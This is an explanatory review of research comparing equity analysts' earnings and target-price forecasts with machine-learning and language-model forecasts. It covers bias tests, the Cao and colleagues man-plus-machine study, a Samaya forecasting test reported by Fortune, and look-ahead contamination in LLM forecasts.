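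In a newer study, Bianchi, Lee, Ludvigson and Ma trained a model on data from 1970 to 2005 and then forecast through 2023, using thousands of economic series and about a million *Wall Street Journal* articles. The model's rules let it depart from the analysts' forecast only when doing so has improved accuracy in tests on the period just before. *Are There Predictable Errors in Investor Expectations?* (National Bureau of Economic Research, 2026) reports that the model's forecasts of annual growth in overall corporate earnings were 63% more accurate than the median analyst's. This adds to the evidence on analysts' optimism, but the study did not test forecasts for single companies three to five years out.

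### Predictable errors in machine forecasts

Predictable errors in analysts' forecasts may not have a psychological cause, although the theory of rough defaults partly attributes them to psychology. *Behavioral Machine Learning?* reports that machine forecasts also failed a standard test of forecasters' rationality.

The test compares changes in a forecast with the error that remains. Suppose analysts raise a forecast from $2.00 to $2.50. If such companies then earn $2.60 on average, analysts raised their forecasts too little, which economists call underreaction. The remaining error is 10 cents for a 50-cent revision, so the slope is 0.2. If the companies earn $2.40 on average, analysts overreacted and the slope is −0.2. A slope of zero means that revisions don't predict errors.

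| Forecaster | Slope at one year | Slope at two years |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 0.114 | −0.003 |
| Ridge regression | 0.006 | −0.606 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.058 | −0.233 |
| Random forest | 0.044 | −0.237 |

One year ahead, analysts underreacted more than any of the three machine learning models. Two years ahead, analysts passed the test for under- and overreaction, but all three models strongly overreacted.

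Shrinking explains part of this. A forecaster wants to know a company's true earning power but sees only a noisy measure of it. With a penalty for large weights, the weight on that measure is

weight = p × S / (S + N + k)

where S is the variance of true earning power, N the variance of the noise in the measure, p the share of earning power that persists into the next year, and k the strength of the penalty. Take S = 1, N = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Without a penalty the weight is 0.60. With k = 0.5 it falls to 0.45, so the forecast rises by 45 cents instead of 60 when the measure improves by a dollar. If the improvement is real, the forecast has moved too little. If it is noise, the forecast shouldn't have moved at all, and the test will record an overreaction. Shrinking therefore pushes the slope up and noise pushes it down, and the researchers argue that noise dominates at two years.

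They tested the mechanism by varying the amount of shrinking in gradient boosting. The slope was 0.675 with the strongest setting and −0.040 with the weakest. A setting in between gave the lowest MSE, 0.901, with a slope of 0.058, so the most accurate version of the model made predictable errors. Removing that predictability, with a setting that made the slope statistically indistinguishable from zero, raised the MSE to 0.923.

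The published version of de Silva and Thesmar undermines the same test in another way. If a forecast contains random noise, an upward revision is partly noise, so the actual result will tend to fall short of the forecast. As noise grows with the horizon, the slope turns negative even if the forecaster does not overreact. Together, the two papers leave little support for using this slope alone to infer how people think.

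Still, shrinking doesn't account for the size of analysts' errors. Sensible forecasters shrink their estimates to lower the MSE, but in de Silva and Thesmar's data, analysts' MSE two and three years ahead was higher than the MSE from simply repeating the latest EPS.

*Behavioral Machine Learning?* also argues that analysts themselves took up machine learning around 2013, when free software made it easy. The researchers looked up the education of 858 analysts and classed 173 as technically trained. After 2013, the one-year slope fell from 0.020 to −0.147 for the technical group and from 0.107 to −0.014 for the others. The evidence that technical training caused the larger fall is weak. The two falls, 0.167 and 0.121, differ by less than 0.05, and the published t-statistics imply a margin of error well above that. The researchers also don't know which analysts used machine learning.

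It found that analysts were more accurate than the models at two years, which complicates the claim that machines do better at that horizon. The analysts' MSE was 1.988, compared with 2.076 for the random forest and 4.011 for ridge regression, even though the models had the analyst consensus as an input. By contrast, van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest beat analysts by 6% with much the same inputs, and De Silva and Thesmar's beat them by 29% without using analysts' forecasts.

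Part of the reason may be the treatment of extreme earnings. De Silva and Thesmar capped the highest and lowest 5% of EPS figures in each year, and Ham had found that extreme results badly distort models trained on squared errors. A robustness check in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* lists two-year errors of only about 0.9 for models with fewer inputs, but these are so close to the paper's one-year errors that they could be a mistake. Ham, as well as Cao and You, also found that machines beat analysts at around two years, so the direction of the result is better supported than its size.

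### Cheap data and limited effort

Analysts' distant forecasts may also have become less useful over time. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2020) followed 14,379 analysts from 1983 to 2017 in *Does Big Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* For each analyst and horizon, they measured how much of the variation in earnings across the analyst's companies the forecasts explained. The score depends only on getting the differences between companies right, so an analyst whose forecasts are all too high by the same amount can still score 100%.

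Forecasts for less than a year ahead explained 79% of the variation, compared with 38% for forecasts three to four years ahead and 31% for four to five. The gap between one-year and five-year forecasts widened after 2000. The share explained rose from about 60% to about 70% for forecasts one year ahead and fell from more than 40% to less than 30% for forecasts five years ahead.

The researchers attribute the change to alternative data. Card spending and satellite pictures of a shop's car park help analysts predict the next quarter's sales, but are of little use in judging whether a new product will succeed in four years. That still takes meetings with managers, scientists and industry experts. Because analysts have limited time and effort, easier access to near-term data can lead them to spend less of it on long-term forecasts.

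Their model makes this precise. An analyst chooses an amount of effort s for the near-term forecast and l for the distant one, at a total cost of

a × s² + b × l² + c × s × l

The last term represents the limit on effort, since work on one forecast makes further work on the other harder. In a made-up example where a, b and c all equal 1 and each unit of effort on either forecast is worth 3 to the analyst, the best choice is one unit on each. If alternative data lower a to 0.75, the best choice becomes 1.5 units on the near term and 0.75 on the distant years.

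Shifting effort from the distant forecast to next year's doesn't always make the distant forecast worse, because what an analyst learns about next year's earnings also helps a little in predicting later ones. According to the model, the distant forecast gets worse overall when next year's earnings are a poor guide to later earnings, or when switching between the two tasks takes a lot of effort.

The trend since 2000 could have other causes. Employers may have begun to reward short-term accuracy more, or distant earnings may have become harder to predict as companies came to depend more on innovation. So the researchers measured how many users of StockTwits, a social network for investors that started in 2009, followed the companies each analyst covered, and how many messages they posted. As an analyst's exposure grew, their short-term forecasts became more informative and their long-term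 forecasts became less informative.

*Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Fresard, 2024) links StockTwits messages to more accurate short-term forecasts and less accurate long-term ones. The effect was stronger when the messages came from short-term traders, when the analyst covered more companies, and when a company's earnings in one year were a weak guide to the next. An unrelated cause is less likely because it would have to produce all three patterns, although StockTwits users don't choose companies at random.

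The model has an implication for automation that the researchers did not test. When near-term data become cheaper, the analyst still does the near-term work, and does more of it. If software produced the near-term forecast with no effort from the analyst, s would be zero, and in the invented case the best choice of l would rise to 1.5, twice the effort the analyst spends on the distant years when data are only cheaper. A bank might not let its analysts use the time this way.

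### Three to five years ahead

For the fourth and fifth years, most research uses analysts' long-term growth rates instead of EPS forecasts. In 1996, Rafael La Porta found that shares with high growth forecasts had low later returns, and he concluded that analysts' expectations were too extreme.

*Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli, La Porta and Shleifer, 2019) attributes this pattern to overreaction. When a company is growing fast, analysts exaggerate the chance that it is one of the few that will keep doing so. Suppose that 2% of all companies sustain fast growth, compared with 10% of those that have recently grown fast. Recent fast growth then makes sustained growth five times as likely, but an analyst who puts the chance at 40% will set growth forecasts far too high for the nine in ten that slow down.

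Growth is hard to forecast five years ahead because so little of it persists. In *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (2003), Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok found that long runs of high earnings growth were about as common as chance would produce. If every company had an even chance of growing faster than the median each year, about one in 32 would do so five years running. They also found that analysts' growth forecasts added little power to predict later growth.

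This is consistent with the finding that analysts' forecasts four to five years ahead explain 31% of the variation in earnings. That figure concerns the level of earnings, and a company that is highly profitable today will probably still be more profitable than average in five years. Anyone can predict that from the company's latest accounts. An analyst would have to forecast changes in earnings to add something, and those changes hardly persist.

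*Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts* tests forecasts from one to five years ahead, using the full set of items in company accounts as inputs. Its most accurate forecast, an average of several machine-learning models, beats the best average of older linear formulas by 11% at one year and by about 6% at five. The machine-learning forecasts are mostly unbiased up to three years ahead but too high at four and five, though less so than those of the older formulas. Long-range forecasts can therefore be too optimistic even without analysts' sales incentives.

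The models also relied more on balance sheet items as the horizon grew. These items accounted for 19% of the total importance of all inputs at one year and 37% at five years, while the share for income statement items, such as profit and sales, fell from 66% to 47%. This makes sense because a company's debts and assets change slowly.

A simple linear formula could reproduce 90% to 94% of the variation in the machine's one-year forecasts, but progressively less at longer horizons. Flexible models improved most on the older formulas for companies at the beginning and end of their life cycle, whose earnings are the hardest to predict.

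The 6% gain at five years is relative to older formulas, which are less accurate than analysts at one year. Whether they are also less accurate at five years is unknown. Direct comparisons between analysts and machine learning stop at three years, and the three-year comparisons lean toward larger and older companies. Beyond three years, the evidence on analysts consists of their growth forecasts and the share of variation their forecasts explain, while the evidence on machine learning consists of errors relative to other formulas, and these measures can't be converted into one another. Even a direct test at five years would have few independent outcomes, because five-year periods that start in successive years overlap.

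None of these studies tests a forecast beyond the fifth year, where most of the share's value lay in the earlier example.

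## A machine that forecast share prices, with and without analysts

The comparisons so far have scored forecasts of earnings. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead compares analysts' target prices with a machine's forecasts of share prices twelve months ahead. (Sean Cao is not the Cao of Cao and You.) The study doesn't test longer horizons, but it examines in detail which companies analysts forecast better and which the machine does. It uses share prices because they are harder for managers to influence than earnings, and managers often try to report earnings just above the consensus forecast.

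### How the machine worked

A draft by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describes the method in detail. Whenever an analyst issued a twelve-month target price, the machine forecast the price of the same share on the same future date, using public information up to the day before. It had four kinds of input:

- Company data: past share prices and returns, earnings over the last three months to three years, and about 40 measures that earlier research had linked to share returns, such as debt and asset growth.
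- Industry data: the number of companies, their average earnings, and measures of competition, one of them taken from what managers write about rivals in annual reports.
- Macroeconomic data: industrial production, consumer prices, the oil price, interest rates and the extra yield on riskier corporate bonds.
- Text: the tone of company filings, which the researchers measured by counting positive and negative words and with a neural network that looked only at passages about performance.

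A later version added news and social media. The researchers left out analysts' past and present forecasts, although share prices partly reflect them, as in Ham's test.

The researchers trained the machine on data from the previous three years. If the market had fallen in one of those years, they extended the window back to three years before the fall, so that the machine had data from both good and bad times. Van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest was trained on one or two years of data, with no such extension.

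As the draft describes this window, a model that makes a forecast in March 2005 would train on target prices issued in December 2004, but nobody could know how accurate those were until December 2005. The draft doesn't mention leaving out such cases. If the researchers kept them, the test has some look-ahead contamination, meaning that the model has already seen part of what it has to predict. The earliest version of the study avoided this problem because it forecast prices at the end of the calendar year, which were all known by the following January.

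The researchers tried six methods and then averaged the best three.

| Method | Share of analysts' target prices it beat |
|---|---|
| Lasso (linear, drops weak inputs) | 24.4% |
| Elastic net (linear, drops or shrinks weak inputs) | 27.2% |
| Support vector regression (linear, ignores small errors) | 44.9% |
| Gradient boosting | 52.9% |
| Random forest | 53.4% |
| Neural network that reads data in time order | 53.5% |
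| Average of the last three | 55.9% |

They write that they "kept training and improving the model until we were confident" it could beat analysts. That was reasonable because they wanted a strong opponent to compare with people. But the win rate therefore describes a machine they stopped improving once it won, and Ham's 3,024 models show how many reasonable designs lose. The table also omits the simplest forecast, that the price will not change.

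### What a win rate of 54.5% means

The results changed between versions of the study. The first version, by Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), covers 2001 to 2016, and the later ones extend to 2018.

| Comparison | 2021 version | 2022 draft | Published paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine beats analysts | 53.7% | 55.9% | 54.5% |
| Machine with analysts' forecasts beats analysts | 57.3% | 57.8% | |
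| Machine with analysts' forecasts beats machine alone | 56.6% | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Analysts, after a correction for bias, beat machine | | 48.2% | 46.5% |

The 54.5% and 57.8% often appear together, as in IR Impact's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (2023), which the researchers wrote themselves. The 57.8% first appeared in the 2022 draft, where the machine alone won 55.9%. Accounts of the published paper, including Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?*, confirm the 54.5%. For the combined model, though, they give its record against the machine alone, 54.8%, so the 57.8% is best treated as approximate.

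A forecaster who was exactly as good as analysts would win 50% of the time. Out of 1,000 target prices, the machine was closer on 545 and the analyst on 455. To get a rough idea of what this implies about accuracy, suppose that both sides' errors follow a bell curve centered on zero and are unrelated. If r is the analysts' typical error divided by the machine's, then

machine's win rate = (2/π) × arctan(r).

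If the machine's and the analysts' typical errors were the same size, the machine's win rate would be 50%. If their errors were also independent of each other, a win rate of 54.5% would require the analysts' typical error to be about 15% larger than the machine's. But the errors are related, because neither side foresees a takeover bid or a failed drug trial. If their correlation is 0.9, the analysts' typical error needs to be only about 6% larger to produce the same win rate.

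A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. A machine that was closer by $1 on 545 shares and further off by $2 on the other 455 would have a larger total error than the analysts. The researchers checked this with a trading test, buying shares for which the machine's forecast was usually above the analysts' and selling the others short. In the published version this earned 0.50% to 0.72% a month more than the portfolio's exposure to known risk factors would explain, so not all of the wins were trivial.

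The 2022 draft covers 820,099 contests, enough to make the gap from 50% statistically significant by the usual tests. But thousands of those contests depend on the same market-wide rise or fall, and there were only 18 years. The machine won about 74% of contests in 2001 and 48% in 2010. The draft also estimates that analysts' chance of winning rose by about one percentage point a year, after allowing for company traits. If nothing else changed, that trend would have erased most of the machine's lead by 2018. The researchers suspect that analysts had begun to use better data and machine learning themselves, as Ham does.

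Analysts' optimism explains less of the machine's lead than the 2022 draft suggested. The median target price in that draft was 8% too high. The researchers corrected the targets much as Ham did, with a second model that predicted analysts' errors. In the draft, this raised the analysts' win rate from 44.2% to 48.2%, closing 69% of the gap to 50%. In the published paper, corrected analysts won 46.5% of the time, according to Maryland Smith Research's *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (2024). They had won 45.5% before the correction, so it closed only 22% of the gap.

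According to Morningstar, analysts beat the machine 69.2% of the time when the researchers set it to forecast earnings one to four quarters ahead, which may be the study's most revealing result. Analysts can learn a good deal about next quarter's earnings from a company's managers, but a share price already includes most of what investors know, so there is less for anyone to add. The machine did beat analysts' target prices, but those are poor forecasts and among the weaker things analysts produce. Market Index (2026), an Australian market-data site, compared consensus targets for 217 shares in April 2025 with prices a year later. Only 19.4% of the prices ended within 10% of the target, and 52.5% ended more than 10% below it.

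### Which companies favor analysts

To find out where analysts or the machine did better, the researchers related the outcomes of 291,331 contests between them to traits of the company and the analyst. Most of the tests compared forecasts for the same company at different times.

| Trait | How the researchers measured it | Favors | Proposed reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intangible assets | An index that includes past research spending and the share of assets that are not physical | Analysts | Judging them takes knowledge of the industry |
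| Small size and little trading | Market value, and how far trades move the price | Analysts | Less public information exists |
| Risk of financial distress | Debt | Analysts | Models learn poorly from rare events |
| Heavy disclosure | Number of 8-K reports, which US companies file on major events | Machine | It can process more documents |

The effects are modest. In the 2022 draft, a rise of one standard deviation in intangible assets or in debt raised an analyst's chance of winning by about three percentage points, from the average of 44% to about 47%. It takes several favorable traits together to put analysts ahead. Individual skill matters about as much. In the published version, analysts who had been better than the median in each of the past five years, about 7% of the total, won 49.3% of the time.

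These tests support the proposed reasons only indirectly, because they measure a company's traits and not what its analysts know. Company accounts record research spending badly, since most of it is treated as an expense rather than an asset. Analysts may do better on research-heavy companies because the machine's data are poor, and better data would then narrow the gap. If their advantage comes from knowing the people and products, better data would help less.

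The evidence that analysts do better with distressed companies is limited because the study measures distress by debt. Debt indicates exposure to trouble, but many indebted companies never get into any. The 2021 version instead measured distress by whether the industry's shares had fallen over the year, and analysts did better by that measure too. Maryland Smith Research gives the pandemic as an example of conditions that favor human analysts, but the study's forecasts stop in 2018, before the pandemic began.

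Other studies agree only in part. Ham found that the machine's lead over analysts was largest at small companies, whereas Cao and colleagues found that analysts do relatively well there. Both can be true, because Ham's best model started from the analysts' forecasts. A lone analyst at a small company can know things that a machine doesn't and also make errors that a machine can correct. Ye's study of earnings forecasts up to a year ahead in 47 stock markets is harder to reconcile with Cao and colleagues' paper. Ye found that richer information favored people, while Cao and colleagues found that more disclosure favored the machine. The difference may come from what was being forecast or from the kind of information.

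### What combining them does to extreme errors

The researchers then gave the machine the analysts' forecasts as well. It received the average of the past 90 days' targets, the analyst's own target, the corrected version of that target, the average target of the historically more accurate half of analysts, and facts such as the analyst's experience. In the 2022 draft, the combined model beat the machine alone in 16 of the 18 years.

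It improved much less against analysts, from 55.9% to 57.8%. Suppose a share ends the year at $50, the analyst's target was $60 and the machine's forecast was $45. A combined forecast of $47 is closer than the machine's, but the machine's was already closer than the analyst's, so the score against analysts doesn't change.

Extreme errors matter more to an investor than narrow wins. The researchers called an error extreme if it exceeded 90% of all analysts' errors on the same company over the past three years. The 2022 draft gives these results:

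| Who made an extreme error | Share of all forecasts | How often the combined model avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 10.8% | 76% |
| Machine | 12.4% | 32% |
| Both (also counted in the rows above) | 2.5% | 15% |

The machine alone avoided the analysts' extreme errors about as often as the combination did, so the 76% is not strong evidence for combining them. Analysts made extreme errors in 10.8% of forecasts, and the machine also made one in only 2.5%. It therefore avoided the error in the other 8.3%, which is 77% of the analysts' extreme errors.

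The combined model's own rate of extreme errors is a better measure, and it can be calculated from the draft's figures. Either the analyst or the machine made an extreme error in 20.7% of forecasts. The combined model repeated the error in 8.9% of all forecasts and made a new one in another 1.0%, where both of the others had been fine. Its total rate was therefore 9.9%, compared with 10.8% for analysts and 12.4% for the machine. That is about a fifth lower than the machine's rate, but only slightly lower than the analysts'.

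The published results are better than the draft's. Analysts made extreme errors in 9.3% of forecasts and the machine in 7.8%. The combined model avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the machine's. (*Man, Machine, and the Future of Work* (2025), published by LSU, the university of one of the researchers, gives 43% for the machine's.) If the combined model made new extreme errors as rarely as in the draft, its overall rate would be roughly 6%, usefully lower than the analysts' or the machine's.

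### Satellite images of car parks

Cao and colleagues also looked for evidence that technology had helped the analysts themselves. Satellite images of retailers' car parks became available for different companies at different dates, and *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data* (Katona, Painter and colleagues, 2025) had used these differences in timing to study who profits from such data. Cao and colleagues compared analysts' win rates at these companies, before and after the images arrived, with win rates at companies the images didn't cover.

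The images alone made no significant difference. Analysts improved only if their employer was hiring people with AI skills, measured by the share of the broker's job advertisements that were for AI jobs. In the 2022 draft, an extra percentage point in that share was associated with a rise of 1.1 to 1.4 points in analysts' win rate at covered companies. This fits the idea that car counts are of little use to analysts unless they have colleagues who can process them.

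The finding that analysts caught up with the machine is the weakest result in the study. Only about 3% of the observations, roughly 1,500 forecasts, concern companies with satellite coverage, and in more than three quarters of all observations the broker had advertised no AI jobs. The estimated effect was more than four times as large in the comparable test in the 2021 version. Brokers that hired AI specialists may also have improved in other ways at the same time, and the researchers couldn't see which analysts used the images. The machine never received the images, and it might have moved ahead again if it had.

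### Whether people and machines complement each other

Cao and colleagues conclude that the future lies in people and machines working together, comparing this to chess, where players once teamed up with programs. In those teams a person chose the move, but in this study the machine took analysts' forecasts as data and made the final forecast itself, as van Binsbergen and colleagues' random forest does. No analyst saw the machine's forecast or decided what to do with it. The study supports the claim that analysts know something the machine doesn't, but it doesn't test whether an analyst who uses a machine forecasts better than the machine alone.

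Research on people working with a machine is less encouraging. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that experiments typically don't find teams that outperform both the person and the machine. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), large language models (LLMs) ranked about 79% of pairs of new ventures correctly, compared with 60% for the best human. Simply combining human judgments with the best model's didn't improve on the model. But in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who could override an LLM's inventory orders added value, often just after a jump in demand that the model had not fully taken into account.

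The difference probably comes from what the people know. In the venture test everyone had the same information, so human judgment mostly added noise. Analysts talk to managers and customers, and some of what they learn reaches their written reports. *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?* (2025) found that the text of those reports helped predict returns beyond what analysts' numerical forecasts and a machine-learning model trained on company data could predict. The case for keeping analysts is therefore stronger where they gather information than where they only interpret documents that a machine can also read.

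That second kind of work has become easier to automate since 2018. The machine in the study reduced a filing to a few scores for its tone, whereas an LLM can follow the filing's argument. A model that reads well may be able to pick up some of what the researchers credit to analysts' institutional knowledge. But in *From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, even the strongest LLMs beat the median analyst's earnings forecast only 40% to 43% of the time.

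Analysts whose forecasts improve a model could still lose their jobs. The combined model uses published forecasts, which cost its owner little, and a fund that profits from them doesn't have to send the broker any trading commissions in return. The model may not need every analyst either, because many of its inputs are averages, and an average of ten targets may be nearly as useful as an average of twenty. Cao and colleagues didn't test how much accuracy the model would lose if half the analysts stopped publishing. They found that analysts at small brokers added as much to the combined model as those at large ones, even though analysts at large brokers did better on their own. A large research department's resources may therefore be worth less to clients who have such a model.

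## Language models that forecast earnings and pick shares

LLMs are trained to predict the next word in huge amounts of text, which also lets them read a company's filings and answer questions about its prospects. In October 2026 Samaya, a startup whose clients include banks and hedge funds, told *Fortune* that its AI could forecast earnings more accurately than analysts. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes how the magazine tested the claim.

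Samaya supplied forecasts for 50 big companies, from Coca-Cola to Carvana, that reported third-quarter results between October 26 and November 5. Each forecast arrived at least a day before the results and covered either EPS or revenue, whichever mattered more for that company. *Fortune* compared the forecasts with Bloomberg's consensus figures. Samaya was closer for 40 of the 50 companies, usually by a wide margin. The article gives these figures:

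| Company | Measure | Samaya | Consensus | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Revenue, $ billion | 34.52 | 34.77 | 34.31 |
| Palantir | Revenue, $ billion | 2.30 | 2.18 | 2.31 |
| UPS | Adjusted EPS, $ | 1.65 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Permian Resources | EPS, $ | 0.69 | 0.625 | 0.69 |
| Yum Brands | EPS, $ | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.56 |

Yum Brands was Samaya's most notable miss. The consensus was also closer for S&P Global, PayPal, Amazon and Google. Maithra Raghu, Samaya's chief executive, said that the consensus was usually more accurate for very big companies, which attract a lot of private research. Samaya had trained its system mostly on public material, such as filings, news reports and interview transcripts. Raghu may add analysts' notes later, but worries that they could bias the system toward the consensus.

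Ten losses are too few to establish a pattern, but Raghu's explanation is consistent with Ham's finding that the machine's lead over analysts was smallest among the largest companies.

This test had a very short horizon. For most of these companies the quarter had ended about four weeks before the first results came out, so Samaya and the analysts were estimating something that had already happened.

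### How much 40 wins out of 50 proves

A fair coin lands heads at least 40 times in 50 tosses about once in 84,000 tries. That would all but rule out luck if the 50 contests were independent, but companies that report in the same fortnight are affected by the same economy, exchange rates and oil price. Samaya's 50 contests came from ten sectors. If all the companies in a sector always went the same way, the test would amount to ten coin tosses, and at least eight heads in ten tosses happens about once in 18 tries. The true probability of getting such a result by luck is somewhere between these two figures.

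A coin flip is also too weak a baseline, because the consensus is usually too low just before results. Analysts tend to be too optimistic a quarter ahead, then cut their forecasts as the date approaches, and managers like to report a figure slightly above the consensus. By early November 2026, 84% of the S&P 500 companies that had reported third-quarter results had beaten the EPS consensus, compared with a five-year average of 78%, according to MarketWatch's *Profit surprises are normalizing* (2026). Fewer companies beat the revenue consensus. EconoTimes' *S&P 500 EPS Beats Outnumber Revenue Beats as Earnings Upside Stays Modest* (2026) puts the share at 66% for those that had reported by October 23, and Estrada (2026), writing in *Fortune* about an earlier quarter, gives a five-year average of 70%.

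A forecaster can exploit this without knowing anything about the companies. If the consensus is $1.00 and the forecast is $1.02, the forecast is closer whenever the company earns more than $1.01. A forecaster who adds a very small amount to every consensus will therefore be closer almost as often as companies beat the consensus. The next table shows how this rule would have done on 50 companies at the autumn's rates, assuming the companies' results are independent.

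| Measure forecast | Share of companies above the consensus | Expected wins out of 50 | Chance of 40 or more wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPS for all 50 | 84% | 42 | 83% |
| EPS for half, revenue for half | 75% on average | 37.5 | about 25% |
| Revenue for all 50 | 66% | 33 | 2% |

Unless most of the 50 forecasts were for revenue, 40 wins is close to what the rule would have achieved.

But Samaya did not follow such a rule. Its forecast was below the consensus for Verizon, which was right, and for Yum Brands, which was wrong. When it beat the consensus, it also mostly did so by a wide margin, which a tiny addition to the consensus cannot do. The consensus plus the usual surprise is therefore a fairer benchmark. MarketWatch's *Corporate America's profit numbers are just barely beating Wall Street's expectations* (2026) reports that S&P 500 companies' earnings have come in 7.5% above estimates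 on average over the past five years. Adding 7.5% to the three EPS forecasts in the earlier table gives $1.74 for UPS, $0.67 for Permian Resources and $1.60 for Yum Brands. Samaya was closer to the actual earnings than this benchmark for the first two and further off for Yum Brands.

The average surprise this autumn was only 2.7%, the smallest since late 2022. A forecaster who had known this in advance would have beaten Samaya on UPS too, with a forecast of $1.66. Three companies that a journalist picked as examples can't settle the matter, but they show how much Samaya's result depends on the forecast it is compared with. A convincing test would compare Samaya's average error over all 50 companies with that of a corrected consensus.

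Samaya had two other advantages. It could use news up to the day before the results, while a consensus usually includes forecasts that analysts made weeks earlier. Brown, Hagerman and colleagues had shown in 1987 that having later news accounts for part of any forecaster's lead. Samaya also approached the magazine itself, and a startup whose forecasts had been losing in private would probably have kept quiet. The test still provides some evidence, because Samaya committed to its forecasts before anyone knew the results. A second and third quarter under the same rules would provide much stronger evidence.

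### Thirteen models reading quarterly filings

In 2024, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave GPT-4 standardized company accounts with the names and dates removed, and reported that it predicted whether earnings would rise or fall more accurately than analysts did. The test covered only the direction of the change, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals*, a study from October 2026, also tests the size of the forecast. Its 13 LLMs read the section of a quarterly filing in which managers discuss the company's results, then forecast earnings per share for the next quarter. The strongest models beat the median analyst in only 40% to 43% of cases and the best individual analyst in 22% to 25%. The study differs from the Samaya test in nearly every respect.

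| | Samaya test | 13 LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Time before the results | A day or more | Usually two to three months |
| Material | Filings, news reports, interview transcripts | One filing, the company's rank on measures such as sales and debt, a summary of analysts' forecasts |
| Model | Samaya's own system | Open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters |
| Figure forecast | EPS or revenue, whichever mattered more | EPS including one-off items |
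| Opponent | The consensus | The median error among individual analysts |
| Sample | 50 companies in one quarter | Filings from 2001 to 2024 |

Some of these differences clearly favored Samaya. It had news from the weeks just before the results and a system built for finance, while the 13 models had to forecast one-off items such as write-offs, which are hard for anyone to predict. However, the models were compared with a weaker benchmark, because a consensus is usually more accurate than a typical analyst in it.

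The models' forecasts were close to the consensus on average but often far from it in individual cases. The average forecast was at the 43rd percentile of analysts' forecasts, but only 41% of the models' forecasts fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts, while 35% were below that range and 24% were above it.

The researchers also told the models to start from the consensus and adjust it. This brought 60% of forecasts into the analysts' range but reduced accuracy. Ham had found the opposite with gradient boosting, where forecasting the analysts' error was one of the most valuable choices. The results probably differ because Ham's model learned from thousands of past errors how large a correction to make, whereas the LLMs were only told in writing to keep the adjustment near zero unless the evidence was strong. Models trained for finance did not reliably do better than general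 ones.

The models did worse than the analysts even though their inputs included the analysts' forecasts and a filing published after those forecasts. Most of the earnings they had to forecast were also already public when they were trained, which should have made the models look better than they were.

### Look-ahead contamination

Look-ahead contamination, in which a model's training data include the outcomes it is meant to predict, is hard to avoid with LLMs. A researcher who trains a random forest on data up to 2005 can be sure that the model has no information about 2006. An LLM, however, is trained on text from all years up to its training cutoff. A test on 2015 earnings is not out-of-sample for a model with a 2025 cutoff, because its training data probably include articles about those earnings.

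*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives an example of a model that appears to remember a past share price move. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares traded up by roughly 318% the next day. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker (the short code for its shares) and the date of the jump, then asked whether the price went up or down, allowing the answer "unknown". The model put a probability of about 99.99% on "up". Because it could answer correctly without the loan announcement, a correct forecast after reading the announcement would not show that it can judge the news.

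Gao and colleagues turned this into a measure. An LLM assigns a probability to every word it could write next, so they could read off the probabilities of the three allowed answers without relying on one reply. Their score is

recall = P(up) + P(down).

The score is near 1 when the model gives a definite direction from only the name and date, and near 0 when it answers "unknown". The average score was well above zero for the years up to the model's cutoff in December 2023 and fell to almost zero the following year.

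The study then tested how much recall inflates forecasts. The model read news headlines and judged whether each was good or bad for the share price. Before the training cutoff, a one-step improvement in its judgment, such as from neutral to good, went with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. That link was stronger by 0.067 points, or about a third, when the recall score was one standard deviation higher. The model also read transcripts of managers' calls with investors and predicted capital spending two quarters ahead. There, the same rise in the recall score went with a 12% stronger link between predicted and actual spending. Neither increase was statistically significant after the cutoff.

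Newer models recall a great deal about past share prices. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The correlation between its ranking of the moves and the true ranking was 0.69. For periods after the model's training cutoff in February 2026, the correlation was 0.25, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero.

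Test data can include information from the future even if the model's training data does not. Many researchers match headlines to share prices by calendar date, which pairs a 4:05 p.m. headline with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought shares for a day after good earnings news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines by date, but lost 0.07% when it could trade only after the headline had appeared. Choosing companies with hindsight can also inflate returns. Wang's 56 large US shares gained 40% in 2020, while the S&P 500 gained 17%, largely because he chose companies that are large today.

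Telling a model to ignore outcomes it memorized in training doesn't work, according to earlier research that Gao and colleagues cite. Some researchers instead hide the names and dates. Others use only outcomes from after the model's training cutoff, or run a live test, in which the model makes its forecasts before the outcomes exist. The Samaya test was live, and researchers use the same approach when they test LLMs on questions about world events.

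### Hiding the names of Chinese companies

In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how LLMs pick shares when names and dates are hidden. Ten LLMs from ten companies each managed a simulated portfolio of large Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. A program replaced every ticker with an alias such as "asset_0006", which changed between runs, and every date with a relative day number. When a model asked for more data, the program looked up the real share and hid the identifying details again before returning the numbers. The returns and price swings stayed accurate.

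To test whether the masking worked, the researchers showed the same masked data to ten LLMs and asked them to identify the company and the date. The best model named the right company on its first guess 3% of the time. Each model got both the company (within five guesses) and the date (to within seven trading days) right at most 1.5% of the time.

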